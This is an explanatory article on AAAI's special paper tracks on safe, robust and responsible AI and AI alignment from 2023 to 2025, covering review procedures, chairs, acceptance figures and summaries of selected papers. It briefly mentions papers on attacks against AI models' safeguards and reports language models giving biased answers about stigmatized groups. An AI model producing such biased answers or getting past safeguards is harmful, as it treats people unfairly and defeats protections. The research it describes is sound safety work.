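# AAAI special paper tracks on safe, robust and responsible AI, 2023–2025

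## How the AAAI special tracks worked and who ran them

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, runs the yearly AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The conference covers research in all branches of AI, including machine learning, computer vision, planning, robotics and ethics. In computer science, conferences publish much of the research that would appear in journals in other fields. Researchers submit full papers, other researchers review them, and the accepted papers appear in a permanent record called the proceedings. AAAI numbers its conferences by year, so AAAI-23 was held in February 2023.

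That year AAAI opened a new special track on Safe and Robust AI (SRAI). It widened the topic in 2024 to Safe, Robust and Responsible AI (SRRAI). AAAI called the 2025 track AI Alignment (AIA) and did not run SRRAI again. *Main Technical Track*, AAAI's general call for papers for 2025, lists only two special tracks, AIA and AI for Social Impact.

### Main track, special track, workshop

A special track is a part of the main conference with its own topic, call for papers and chairs. Most papers at AAAI go to the main track, which takes any subject within AI. According to the 2024 general call, also titled AAAI's *Main Technical Track*, both kinds of track ran on the same schedule, but reviewers judged special-track papers by a different rubric. AAAI wanted every paper to be significant, novel, sound, relevant and clear. The SRRAI rubric emphasized how well a paper's methods fit what safety,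 robustness and responsibility require of an AI system. The rubric for AI for Social Impact, an older special track, focused on the importance of the social problem and how well the technique suited it.

AAAI let authors choose their track, but advised that a paper whose main contribution was a method, and whose link to safety was weak, might do better in the main track. Authors could presumably submit papers squarely about safety there too, so the special tracks are only a sample of the safety research at AAAI.

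A workshop is a small meeting held alongside the conference, and is less formal than a track. Its organizers choose their own reviewers and publish their own proceedings, if any. AAAI-23 had a workshop on almost the same subject as the new track. The Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety, or SafeAI, met for the fifth time on February 13 and 14, 2023, the last two days of the conference. Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* that the workshop's committee accepted 17 full papers and 11 posters from 48 submissions. The acceptance rate was 35% for full papers and 58% overall, much higher than the main conference's rate that year.

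The reviewing was lighter as well. At least two committee members read each paper, and they could see who had written it (single-blind review), whereas AAAI hides authors and reviewers from each other (double-blind review). In their call for papers, the SafeAI 2023 organizers also invited work that would not have fit in a technical track, including position papers of five to seven pages and proposals for talks without a paper. At the meeting, speakers gave short pitches and then joined a group debate, in which an appointed discussant criticized the session's papers. The papers appeared outside AAAI's proceedings, in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2023 (SafeAI 2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023), volume 3381 of the online workshop series CEUR-WS.

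Several people took part in both the workshop and the special tracks. Xiaowei Huang of the University of Liverpool helped organize the workshop and co-wrote a paper in the SRAI track. Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London reviewed for the workshop and had three papers in the track. Sumanta Dey, Pallab Dasgupta and Soumyajit Dey presented a method for safe reinforcement learning (training a system by reward while limiting dangerous behavior) at the 2023 workshop and had another paper on the subject in the SRRAI track a year later. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote a 2023 workshop paper on attacks against reinforcement-learning systems, later chaired the AIA track.

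### One paper through the process

Researchers submitted papers to the AAAI-24 special track in the same way as any other AAAI paper. The only extra step was to select the special track, according to AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI*. For example, a research group that had found a way to prove that a neural network steering a robot will keep it clear of obstacles could have submitted its result this way.

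The authors would also have picked keywords, which conferences use to match papers with reviewers. The SRRAI call listed 18 keywords, including "SRAI: Safe Control" and "SRAI: Formal Methods for AI Systems", either of which would have suited the robot paper. The "SRAI" prefix came from the previous year's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI*, which listed 14 keywords. AAAI kept all 14 and added four, on explainability and on generative AI.

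Abstracts were due on August 8, 2023, full papers on August 15, and any code or supplementary material on August 18. All authors had to complete a checklist on whether others could reproduce their results, and AAAI expected them to be available for a light reviewing load.

AAAI then reviewed papers in two phases, as it explained in its *Review Process*. In phase 1, two reviewers read each paper. If both were sufficiently negative, AAAI rejected the paper on September 27 without giving the authors a chance to reply. Otherwise, AAAI assigned more reviewers in phase 2, who could not see the phase 1 reviews until they had submitted their own, so the earlier opinions could not influence them. In early November, the authors could respond to all the reviews at once. The reviewers and the senior members above them then discussed the paper and the response, and AAAI sent out its decisions on December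 9.

If NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had just rejected a paper with an average score of at least 4.9, its authors could also submit it directly to phase 2 of AAAI-24, along with its NeurIPS reviews. AAAI dropped this route for 2025.

How bad did two reviews have to be to sink a paper? AAAI gave no threshold for 2024, but it did for the year before. In a one-page outline of the AAAI-23 process, AAAI listed three ways into phase 2:

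- at least one of the two reviewers recommended a "weak accept" or better;
- fewer than two reviews had come in;
- a senior committee member or area chair rescued the paper.

A paper needed only one mildly favorable reviewer out of two to reach phase 2, where at least two more reviewed it. In the last step of the outline, associate program chairs made recommendations and the program chairs of the whole conference decided. They could depart from the senior reviewers' advice where it did not match the reviews, where the discussion had left major problems unresolved, or where some reviewers had been harsher than others. The outline does not mention special-track chairs, so it is unclear how much say they had over which papers were accepted.

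Accepted papers from the special tracks went into the same proceedings as the rest of the conference. In 2023 the SRAI papers shared a printed volume with AI for Social Impact. In 2024 the track got its own issue, number 19 of volume 38 in AAAI's index of the proceedings. The 2025 alignment papers also had their own issue, number 26 of volume 39. Walsh, Shah and Kolter edited it as *AAAI-25 Special Track on AI Alignment* (2025). It runs to 586 pages and came out on April 11, 2025, about five weeks after the conference.

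### The three editions and their chairs

Ashkan Jasour, one of the first chairs, announced the new track to researchers on a mailing list in July 2022, seven months before the conference (Jasour (2022), in *AAAI-23 Special Track on Safe and Robust AI*). The table compares the three editions. Its paper counts are the numbers of entries in the tables of contents that AAAI (2023), AAAI (2024) and AAAI (2025) published with the proceedings.

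| Conference | Place and dates | Special track | Chairs | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-23 | Washington, DC, February 7–14, 2023 | Safe and Robust AI (SRAI) | Chuchu Fan (Massachusetts Institute of Technology), Ashkan Jasour (Jet Propulsion Laboratory, JPL), Reid Simmons (Carnegie Mellon University) | 76 |
| AAAI-24 | Vancouver, February 20–27, 2024 | Safe, Robust and Responsible AI (SRRAI) | Fan, Jasour and Simmons, with Tatsunori Hashimoto (Stanford University) and Balaraman Ravindran (Indian Institute of Technology Madras) | 109 |
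| AAAI-25 | Philadelphia, February 25 – March 4, 2025 | AI Alignment (AIA) | Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Lindsay Sanneman (Massachusetts Institute of Technology), Cem Anil and Joe Benton (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Mila) | 66 |

AAAI's own list of papers accepted for SRRAI in 2024 also has 109 entries (AAAI, 2024).

All three founding chairs stayed on in 2024, when AAAI broadened the topic, and two people joined them. None of the five chaired the 2025 alignment track. The list of organizers for the 2025 conference has five new names under "AI Alignment Chairs" and no chairs for SRRAI (AAAI, 2024). The earlier chairs worked at universities or, in Jasour's case, at JPL, the NASA laboratory that Caltech manages. Two of the 2025 chairs worked at Anthropic, a company that builds large AI models, and Bengio came from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

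### The reviewers

AAAI's reviewing committee has three layers below the chairs. Program committee members write the reviews, senior members supervise them and lead the discussion of each paper, and area chairs oversee the senior members. For AAAI-23 as a whole, AAAI's outline lists 6,782 program committee members, 879 senior members and 228 area chairs. Each ordinary member wrote four reviews on average, for a total of around 27,000, or about three per submission. That is roughly consistent with about half of the papers having stopped after their first two reviews and the others having received four.

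A committee of that size is hard to police, and AAAI took some precautions in 2023. It partly randomized paper assignments to make it harder for authors and friendly reviewers to arrange to be matched, and it balanced reviewers by region and seniority. Software flagged reviews that were much too short or whose overall verdict seemed inconsistent with their detailed ratings. AAAI asked the reviewers who wrote the short ones to add detail, and alerted senior committee members to any remaining problems.

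It is not known which of these people reviewed for the special tracks. AAAI's 2024 conference website lists the program committee, senior program committee and area chairs for the whole conference, but has no separate page for SRRAI. The 2023 call and the 2025 list of organizers give the special-track chairs but no reviewers, so only the chairs of the three editions are known by name. The organizers of the SafeAI workshop, by contrast, thanked all 53 members of their committee by name.

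The special tracks may still have had their own reviewers. A Lancaster University staff record from the following year, *Fourty-Seventh AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26)*, lists a researcher as a senior program committee member for the alignment track. This suggests that the track had a dedicated committee in 2026, but it is weak evidence about earlier years.

### How hard it was to get in

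Across the whole conference, AAAI accepted 1,721 of 8,777 submissions (19.6%) in 2023, according to the University of Oxford's *Outstanding Paper Award at AAAI23 Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. In 2025, it accepted 3,032 of 12,957 (23.4%), according to Cohen (2025) in *ISI @ AAAI-25*.

The 2024 figures come from a less official source, the *AAAI 2024 Venue Overview* on Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics. It lists 9,862 submissions and 2,342 acceptances, a rate of 23.7%. The submission count is probably right, because Cohen reports that the 2025 total exceeded the previous year's record by more than 3,000, and that total is 3,095 higher than Paper Copilot's 2024 count.

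No submission counts are available for the individual tracks, so their acceptance rates are unknown. The paper IDs in AAAI's list of SRRAI papers can't be used to estimate the track's submissions, because they are scattered between 20 and 13,760, which means that AAAI numbered the track's papers in the same sequence as everything else. If SRRAI had accepted papers at the same rate as the conference, its 109 papers would have come from about 460 submissions. This is only a rough guess, because a track with its own rubric could easily have been stricter or more lenient than average.

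SRAI papers made up 4.4% of the 1,721 papers accepted in 2023. That total includes special-track papers, since the University of Oxford counts among the 1,721 the winner of that year's Outstanding Paper award, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, which was an SRAI paper. If the later totals also include the special tracks, SRRAI made up 4.7% of accepted papers in 2024 and AIA 2.2% in 2025. AIA accepted 43 fewer papers than SRRAI had the year before, while the conference as a whole accepted almost 700 more.

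## Safety and robustness in the 2023 track

In the 2023 call, AAAI wrote that AI systems were spreading into medicine, robotics and safety-critical systems, although many of the algorithms behind them could not guarantee safety and coped badly with uncertainty. It wanted research on three subjects:

- the safety and robustness of AI systems in general;
- algorithms that can analyze and guarantee their own safety and robustness;
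- algorithms that can analyze the safety and robustness of other systems.

The second aim would cover a robot controller that checks before each move whether it can still stop in time, and the third would cover a program that tests whether someone else's neural network could ever steer a car off the road.

AAAI also expected papers to make a fundamental contribution and to apply to the complexity and uncertainty of the real world. It seems to have been flexible about the second condition. Of the four papers described below, one is pure theory, one uses small grid worlds, one uses standard image datasets, and only OpenAI's draws on a working product.

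### Safe but not robust

In the call, safety meant assurance that a system will "reasonably avoid unsafe and irrecoverable situations", and robustness meant that the system keeps working through disturbances, failures and new circumstances. A system can be safe without being robust, as in the case of shielding.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, which is a problem if the errors are dangerous. A shield filters out actions that could lead to disaster. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) built shields for agents that cannot see everything around them.

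The shield requires a model of which states each action can lead to, but not of how likely each outcome is. A program tracks every state the agent might be in and updates this set after each action and observation. The shield allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, the agent will still have a way to avoid every bad state for certain and to reach its goal with probability one.

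Carr and colleagues tested this on six grid-based tasks, such as crossing a maze of hidden traps or escaping a faster robot. The table gives their results for REINFORCE, one of the five learning algorithms they used, averaged over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and an agent could break the safety rule at most once per episode.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
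|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent broke the rule in about 63% of its training episodes. The shield often sped up learning too, because the agent wasted less time on disasters. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 with one. The shield helped much less in the escape task, where a random agent reached the door 1% of the time without it and 8% with it.

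The zeros in the table depend on the map being accurate. Carr and colleagues proved that the guarantee carries over to the real environment if the map shows exactly the transitions that are possible there. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, extra transitions on the map don't weaken the guarantee, but missing ones do. Suppose a wet floor sometimes makes a robot slide two squares instead of one, and the map leaves this out. The shield would then let the robot step towards a trap two squares away. The proof of safety covers only the floor its designers described, so the robot is not robust to a change in that floor.

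The track also included work on robustness without a separate safety condition. Wang, Velasquez and colleagues looked for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the best worst-case average reward over a range of possible environments, according to the abstract in AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2023 best paper winners* (2023). An agent with such a policy would perform well in an environment its designers had not expected, but it could still pass through a dangerous state if doing so brought enough reward.

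Work on shields has continued since, for example in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025).

### What the track accepted

The table below groups the 76 papers in AAAI's table of contents by title alone. Papers that prove or check properties of a system count as verification, even if the system is a controller. Papers on training a network to resist attacks or perturbations count as adversarial robustness. Many titles would fit two groups, but each paper is placed in only one, so the counts are approximate.

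| Topic | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe reinforcement learning, planning and control | 19 | Traffic signals that avoid collisions |
| Uncertainty and unfamiliar or noisy data | 16 | Learning from wrongly labeled examples |
| Adversarial robustness | 15 | Clothing-like patches that fool infrared detectors |
| Formal verification | 10 | Proofs about neural networks that control machines |
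| Privacy and ownership | 7 | Watermarks for language models |
| Other | 9 | Repairing neural networks after deployment |

More than a third of the papers are about control or verification, which fits a call written by three roboticists and control researchers. Privacy and ownership were not among the call's nine listed topics, but AAAI had said the list was not exhaustive.

Only two titles mention language models, and none mentions alignment, partly because of timing. Full papers were due on August 15, 2022, according to the copy of the call for papers circulated by the IEEE Control Systems Society, and OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later.

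Some of the conference's work on these subjects appeared outside the track. AAAI named 12 "distinguished papers" that year. AIhub's list of them includes one on networks that withstand a wide range of attacks and another on attackers who exploit a model's explanations. Neither was in the track, although the paper by Wang, Velasquez and colleagues was.

### The prize-winning paper

AAAI gives its Outstanding Paper award for technical contribution and exposition, and committee members recommend candidates during blind review. Skalse and Abate's winning paper is purely mathematical and addresses the practical concern of whether a machine can correctly infer what people want by watching them.

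In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores each step, and the agent learns a policy that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behavior. Researchers have used it to study animals and to teach robots from demonstrations. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were mainly interested in using it to learn human preferences.

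Any such inference needs an assumption about how preferences lead to behavior. Skalse and Abate call this the behavioral model and define it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Most IRL algorithms use one of three:

- **Optimality.** The agent always takes a best action.
- **Boltzmann rationality.** The agent takes better actions more often. It chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward it can expect if it takes $a$ and then acts optimally. The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly it favors better actions.
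- **Maximal causal entropy.** The agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for randomness in its choices, with a weight $\alpha$ on the bonus.

Real people don't behave exactly like any of these, so the model is always somewhat wrong, or misspecified. How wrong can it be before the inferred preferences are wrong too?

#### When two reward functions count as the same

Many reward functions produce the same behavior, so an observer can't recover the exact one. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) therefore accepted any reward function equivalent to the true one, in one of two senses. Two reward functions are OPT-equivalent if they have the same optimal policies, and ORD-equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. ORD-equivalence is stricter, and Skalse and Abate suggested that it may be more appropriate for complex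 environments, where nobody can compute the optimal policy.

They proved that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when a combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ gives each state a number and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay (potential shaping);
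- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its expected reward (S′-redistribution).

Potential shaping is harmless because the added terms cancel along any path, except for one that depends only on the starting state.

#### The definition of robustness

Suppose that people really behave according to a model $g$, but the algorithm assumes a model $f$. If the true reward function is $R^*$, the algorithm sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and looks for a reward function $R_H$ that would explain it, so that $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. For a given kind of equivalence, $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

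1. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent. In other words, the algorithm would get an acceptable answer if its model were true.
2. $f$ and $g$ are different.
3. $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, so the algorithm never sees behavior that its model rules out.
4. If $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, then $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent.

The fourth condition matters most, since it means that every reward function that fits the data is acceptable. Skalse and Abate also found a way to list every $g$ to which a model $f$ is robust. These are exactly the models, other than $f$ itself, that result from changing the reward function in a way that preserves equivalence and then applying $f$.

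#### A worked example

An agent faces a one-step choice between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. It is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$, so it picks the better option with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88%. An observer who sees repeated choices of this kind but assumes $\beta = 1$ infers a reward gap of 2, twice the real one, because an agent with $\beta = 1$ would need that gap to choose the better option 88% of the time. The observer still ranks the options correctly, because doubling every reward leaves the order of all policies unchanged.

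An observer who assumed the agent was optimal would do worse. An optimal agent would sometimes choose each option only if they were equally good, so the observer would conclude from the other 12% of choices that the agent has no preference between them.

#### The results

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
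| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong $\alpha$ only |

The Boltzmann model is fairly robust to wrong assumptions about $\beta$. A person might think hard about buying a house but hardly at all about lunch, so that $\beta$ differs between decisions. An observer who assumes a single $\beta$ will still identify the optimal policies, but may misjudge which of two imperfect policies the person would prefer.

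None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor. For example, an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for the same reward. If its discount factor is 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9, so taking the reward now is better. An observer who thinks the discount factor is 0.5 could explain this choice with a delayed reward of 1.8, which would also be worth 0.9. But with the real discount factor, a delayed reward of 1.8 is worth 1.62, so the inferred reward would wrongly favor waiting.

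Wrong beliefs about the dynamics (where each action leads) cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate proved both results for a very broad class of models, so a more realistic account of human behavior would probably not avoid the problem. The discounting result does not apply in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. They found that result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

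The main weakness of the analysis is that it treats every answer as either right or wrong. A discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.98 fails the test, though Skalse and Abate expected such small errors to give similar policies. They also assumed unlimited data. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers degrees of error, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later gave a longer treatment. Skalse and Abate also had a paper in the 2025 alignment track.

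### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Skalse and Abate studied errors in a system's assumptions. Another paper in the track was about runtime monitors, which catch a neural network's errors while it runs by rejecting predictions that look unsafe. Many researchers had designed monitors to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike the data the network learned from.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers should judge monitors by how well they catch a network's errors, not by how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. Guérin and colleagues called the inputs that a network gets wrong "out-of-model-scope".

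They also thought the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) was too vague. When they brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It is hard to say at which step the photographs stopped being like the training data.

The main experiment paired each of three image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed new kinds of object, three had distortions such as blur, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. Testing each pairing with two network designs gave 54 scenarios. Because the unfamiliar images were known, the experiment could simulate a perfect OOD detector. Even with new objects, the easiest case, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It did worse with distortions and attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

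The 7% depends heavily on the mix of images. A network that is 95% accurate on 10,000 familiar images makes 500 errors on them. If it also misclassifies all 10,000 images of a new kind of object, a perfect OOD detector misses 500 of the 10,500 errors, or about 5%. If there are only 100 new images, it misses 500 of 600, or about 83%. Most real systems presumably see far more familiar inputs than new ones, so the problem could be much worse in practice than in the experiment.

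Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that OOD tests did not reliably show which caught the most errors. They also suggested fitting a monitor only on the training images that the network gets right. For one monitor, this raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, a small but statistically significant gain, with almost no change in false alarms.

Others have since adopted their distinction. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) used it in a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied it to camera-based aircraft landing.

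### A hard case: detecting undesired text

OpenAI's paper in the track, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), described a model that labels text as sexual, hateful, violent, harassing or related to self-harm, with three further labels for the most severe cases. OpenAI offered the model to developers, who could use it to check the inputs and outputs of a language model.

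The main difficulty was that undesired text is rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm, so people labeling random samples would have found almost none. The team instead used active learning, in which the current model's scores help determine what people label next. In each of three rounds, the model scored 500,000 pieces of text from OpenAI's services, and the team picked about 2,000, some at random, some scored as likely to be undesired, and some with inconclusive scores. About 40% of the chosen texts were undesired, compared with 3.4% in a random sample.

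The team compared its model with Perspective, a tool for detecting toxic comments, on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means finding more undesired text with fewer false alarms. On OpenAI's test set, the new model scored 0.80 for hateful text and Perspective scored 0.69. On a test set from Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, Perspective scored higher in four of five categories. Each tool did better on the test set that used its own definitions, so these results don't settle which was better. The OpenAI model scored slightly higher on two outside collections of hate speech, which are a fairer test.

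An early version of the model labeled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, and extra training examples reduced this kind of bias without removing it. Odd spacing and misspellings could also cause errors. Only about 5% of the training data was not in English.

The work clearly fits the robustness part of the call, which listed coping with a shift from training data to real use as a topic. A model trained only on public data scored 0.06 in the self-harm category on text from OpenAI's services. Adding synthetic examples and labeled text from those services raised the score to 0.62.

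The OpenAI paper's fit with the call's safety aims is more doubtful, because the call was for assurance and a classifier gives only a score. Carr and colleagues could mark the dangerous squares of a grid, but no such map exists for text. The OpenAI team noted that its system would label "I will kill you" as violent, although the same words might be acceptable in a novel, and that it had designed its categories mainly around American data. The paper comes closest to the call's third aim, algorithms that analyze other systems, but its model classifies individual texts, not the system that wrote them.

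Strictly, the paper belongs under robustness and only loosely under safety. Its acceptance suggests that AAAI was already willing to count harmful text as a safety problem. Later work on the same task moved further away from robots and controllers. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) tested large language models as detectors for text, images and video, and *ProGuard* (2025) used at least 20 categories, including false information.

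## Responsible AI in the 2024 track

For the 2024 call, AAAI added to the text of the 2023 call and kept every aim, topic and keyword. Most of the additions concern generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content.

| Part of the call | Kept from 2023 | Added in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | AI is spreading without guarantees of safety | Generative systems can make things up, leak information and produce toxic content |
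| Aims | Three, on safety and robustness | Mechanisms for building responsible and trustworthy systems |
| Topics | Nine | Transparency and explanation; fairness; problems specific to generative AI |
| Keywords | 14 | Explainability; factuality, security and privacy of generative AI (one each) |

AAAI's call did not define "responsible". It mentioned "responsible AI principles" without naming any, so the three new topics are the best guide to what it meant. Other organizers at AAAI-24 defined the word by listing topics. The call for the *2nd Workshop on Deployable AI @ AAAI 2024* named fairness, ethics, privacy, explainability and security. *AAAI Workshop on Responsible Language Model (ReLM) 2024*, a notice from the Association for Computational Linguistics, listed bias, transparency, privacy and security. All three included fairness and some form of openness, but the special track's call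 mentioned privacy only in connection with generative AI and left out ethics.

AAAI did not fully work the additions into the old text. The sentence summarizing the track's scope still mentioned only safety and robustness. Fairness became a topic but got no keyword, so anyone submitting a fairness paper would have had to choose a keyword about something else, which probably made it harder for AAAI to find suitable reviewers.

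### What the new topics brought in

The table places each of the 109 papers in AAAI's table of contents in one group, based mostly on its title. As with the 2023 grouping, the counts are approximate.

| Topic | Listed in | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty and unfamiliar or noisy data | Both calls | 19 | Predicting the paths of other vehicles |
| Adversarial robustness | Both calls | 17 | Decision trees that resist attacks |
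| Safe reinforcement learning, planning and control | Both calls | 16 | Learning safely from yes-or-no feedback |
| Formal verification and testing | Both calls | 10 | Proofs about compressed neural networks |
| Explanation and interpretability | 2024 only | 14 | Explanations suited to a user's expertise |
| Generative AI | 2024 only | 10 | Erasing a concept from an image generator |
| Fairness and bias | 2024 only | 9 | Fair rules for multi-stage selection |
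| Privacy and ownership | Neither, except for generative AI | 12 | Watermarks for neural networks |
| Other | Neither | 2 | Moral choices in text-based games |

About 62 of the 2024 papers would have fitted the 2023 call, and another 33 were on the new topics. In 2023, the first four groups together had 60 papers. The older subjects therefore stayed about the same size, and nearly all of the track's growth came from the new ones. Some of the generative AI papers were about attacks on AI models' safeguards.

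AAAI scheduled 27 talks from the track for February 25, 2024, in four time slots and two rooms. Nine were on the new topics, roughly in proportion to those topics' share of the papers. Generative AI had ten papers but only one talk. The day's schedule included three of the five track papers described below, omitting the ones on bias in language models and on traffic signals.

### Bias against stigmatized groups

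*SocialStigmaQA* (Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues, 2024) tests language models for bias related to 93 stigmas documented in the United States, including having facial scars, living in a trailer park and being voluntarily childless. Earlier tests had mostly covered protected characteristics such as race and gender.

SocialStigmaQA tests language models on 37 everyday situations in which someone asks for advice. For example, a family doctor asks whether to turn away a new patient who has a certain stigma. Each question comes in three versions: a plain one, one in which the person asking expresses doubt, and one that adds a positive remark. The test has 10,360 questions in total, of which 10,323 combine the three versions of each situation with 93 stigmas and 37 mention no stigma. An answer counts as biased if it goes against the stigmatized person. Two large open models gave biased answers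 to between 45% and 59% of the questions, depending on the prompt and the method used to select output words.

The overall percentage doesn't separate prejudice from reasonable caution. Turning away a patient because of facial scars is plainly prejudice, but the list also includes gang members, and some caution about them may be reasonable.

Two years later, Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2026) put the same questions to three newer models in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, which appeared in the AI Alignment track of AAAI-26. The models gave biased answers to between 25% and 34% of the questions. These rates are lower than the earlier ones but not comparable with them, because Gueorguieva and Caliskan removed the option of answering "can't tell" and counted any reply without a clear yes or no as unbiased.

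The models gave biased answers to 60% of questions about stigmas that people see as threatening, such as a criminal record, but only 11% of those about sociodemographic stigmas, such as old age. Gueorguieva and Caliskan suggested that developers' work on protected groups may explain the lower rate. The blunt scoring could also account for part of the 60%.

They also tested guardrails, which are separate models that flag harmful inputs. They assumed that flagging a question would have prevented a biased answer to it, rather than running the language models again.

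| Model and guardrail | Biased answers before | Biased answers after | Questions flagged for any harm | Questions flagged as bias or hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, with Granite Guardian | 24.6% | 14.2% | 31.9% | 0.8% |
| Mistral, with Mistral Moderation | 32.9% | 25.1% | 23.5% | 6.1% |
| Llama, with Llama Guard | 33.5% | 32.1% | 7.6% | 0.4% |

Blocking questions at random would also prevent some biased answers, so these drops are less impressive than they look. If Mistral's guardrail had flagged a random 23.5% of the questions, biased answers would have fallen to about 25.2%, almost exactly the actual result. Llama Guard did worse than chance by this measure, and only Granite Guardian did better. The guardrails also seem to have reacted to keywords. For instance, Llama Guard labeled questions about someone who had had sex for money as sex crimes.

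*SDARE-Bench* (2026) has since used conversations between two people and in groups, instead of single questions, to test how models detect and respond to stigma.

### People who withhold their data

In *I Prefer Not To Say*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to use the data that people choose to share without penalizing those who don't share theirs. For example, a health insurer might offer its customers a fitness app and use the data to set prices. People who exercise are more likely to sign up, so an ordinary model will learn that those who don't sign up cost more, and the insurer will charge them extra for keeping their data private.

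Under their rule, Protected User Consent, the prediction for someone who withholds data is $E[Y \mid b]$, where $Y$ is the cost and $b$ is the basic facts that everyone provides. This is the average cost for everyone with the same basic facts, including those who shared data. For someone who shares, the model also uses the shared data. Leemann and colleagues proved that no model could be more accurate on average without drawing conclusions from the choice to withhold.

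In one example from Leemann and colleagues, three customers live in the same state and have the same insurance plan. Two share their fitness scores and cost $3,000 and $5,000, and the third shares nothing and costs $64,000. An ordinary model trained on only these three would predict $64,000 for the next person who withholds data. The protected model predicts $24,000, the average of all three. To train it, they add a copy of each sharer's record with the optional data deleted, so that the model can no longer infer anything about a person from missing data.

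The method was tested on eight real datasets. One was used to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with the number of prior offenses as the optional item. Among people who withheld this item, 51% received a favorable prediction from a model that did not use it at all, compared with only 33% from an ordinary model that used it when available. With the protected model, the figure was again 51%.

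Protection made the model somewhat less accurate. When people shared the optional item only if it helped them, the protected model was wrong about 41% of defendants, compared with 37% for the unrestricted model and 43% for the model that did not use the item.

In six of the eight datasets, Leemann and colleagues simulated the withholding of data, so the size of the penalty in real life is uncertain. The protected predictions can also create a financial shortfall that accuracy figures don't show. In the insurance example, the predictions for the three customers total $32,000 ($3,000, $5,000 and $24,000), but their actual costs are $72,000. If people who withhold data really do cost more, an insurer that priced this way would have to recover the difference from its customers in general, which may be a fair price for privacy.

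### Do explanations help people decide?

Many explanation methods highlight the parts of an input that pushed a model towards its prediction. Two papers in the track tested whether these highlights help the people who make the final decision.

Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, were worried about overreliance, meaning that people follow a model when it is wrong. They compared an explanation to a lawyer's argument for one side and wondered whether people would judge better if they heard the other side too. In their experiment, 178 people each judged whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone saw the same predictions from one model, which was wrong about eight of the reviews. The participants were split into four groups:

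- one saw only the predictions;
- one also saw the words that supported each prediction;
- one saw those words plus an explanation from a second model that disagreed;
- one saw the words for and against, all from the first model.

People who saw the dissenting explanation followed the model's mistakes significantly less often than people who saw only the supporting one. They also followed them less often than people who saw both kinds of evidence from a single model, so the benefit didn't come just from having more information. Contrary to what Reingold and colleagues expected, a supporting explanation did not increase overreliance compared with the prediction alone.

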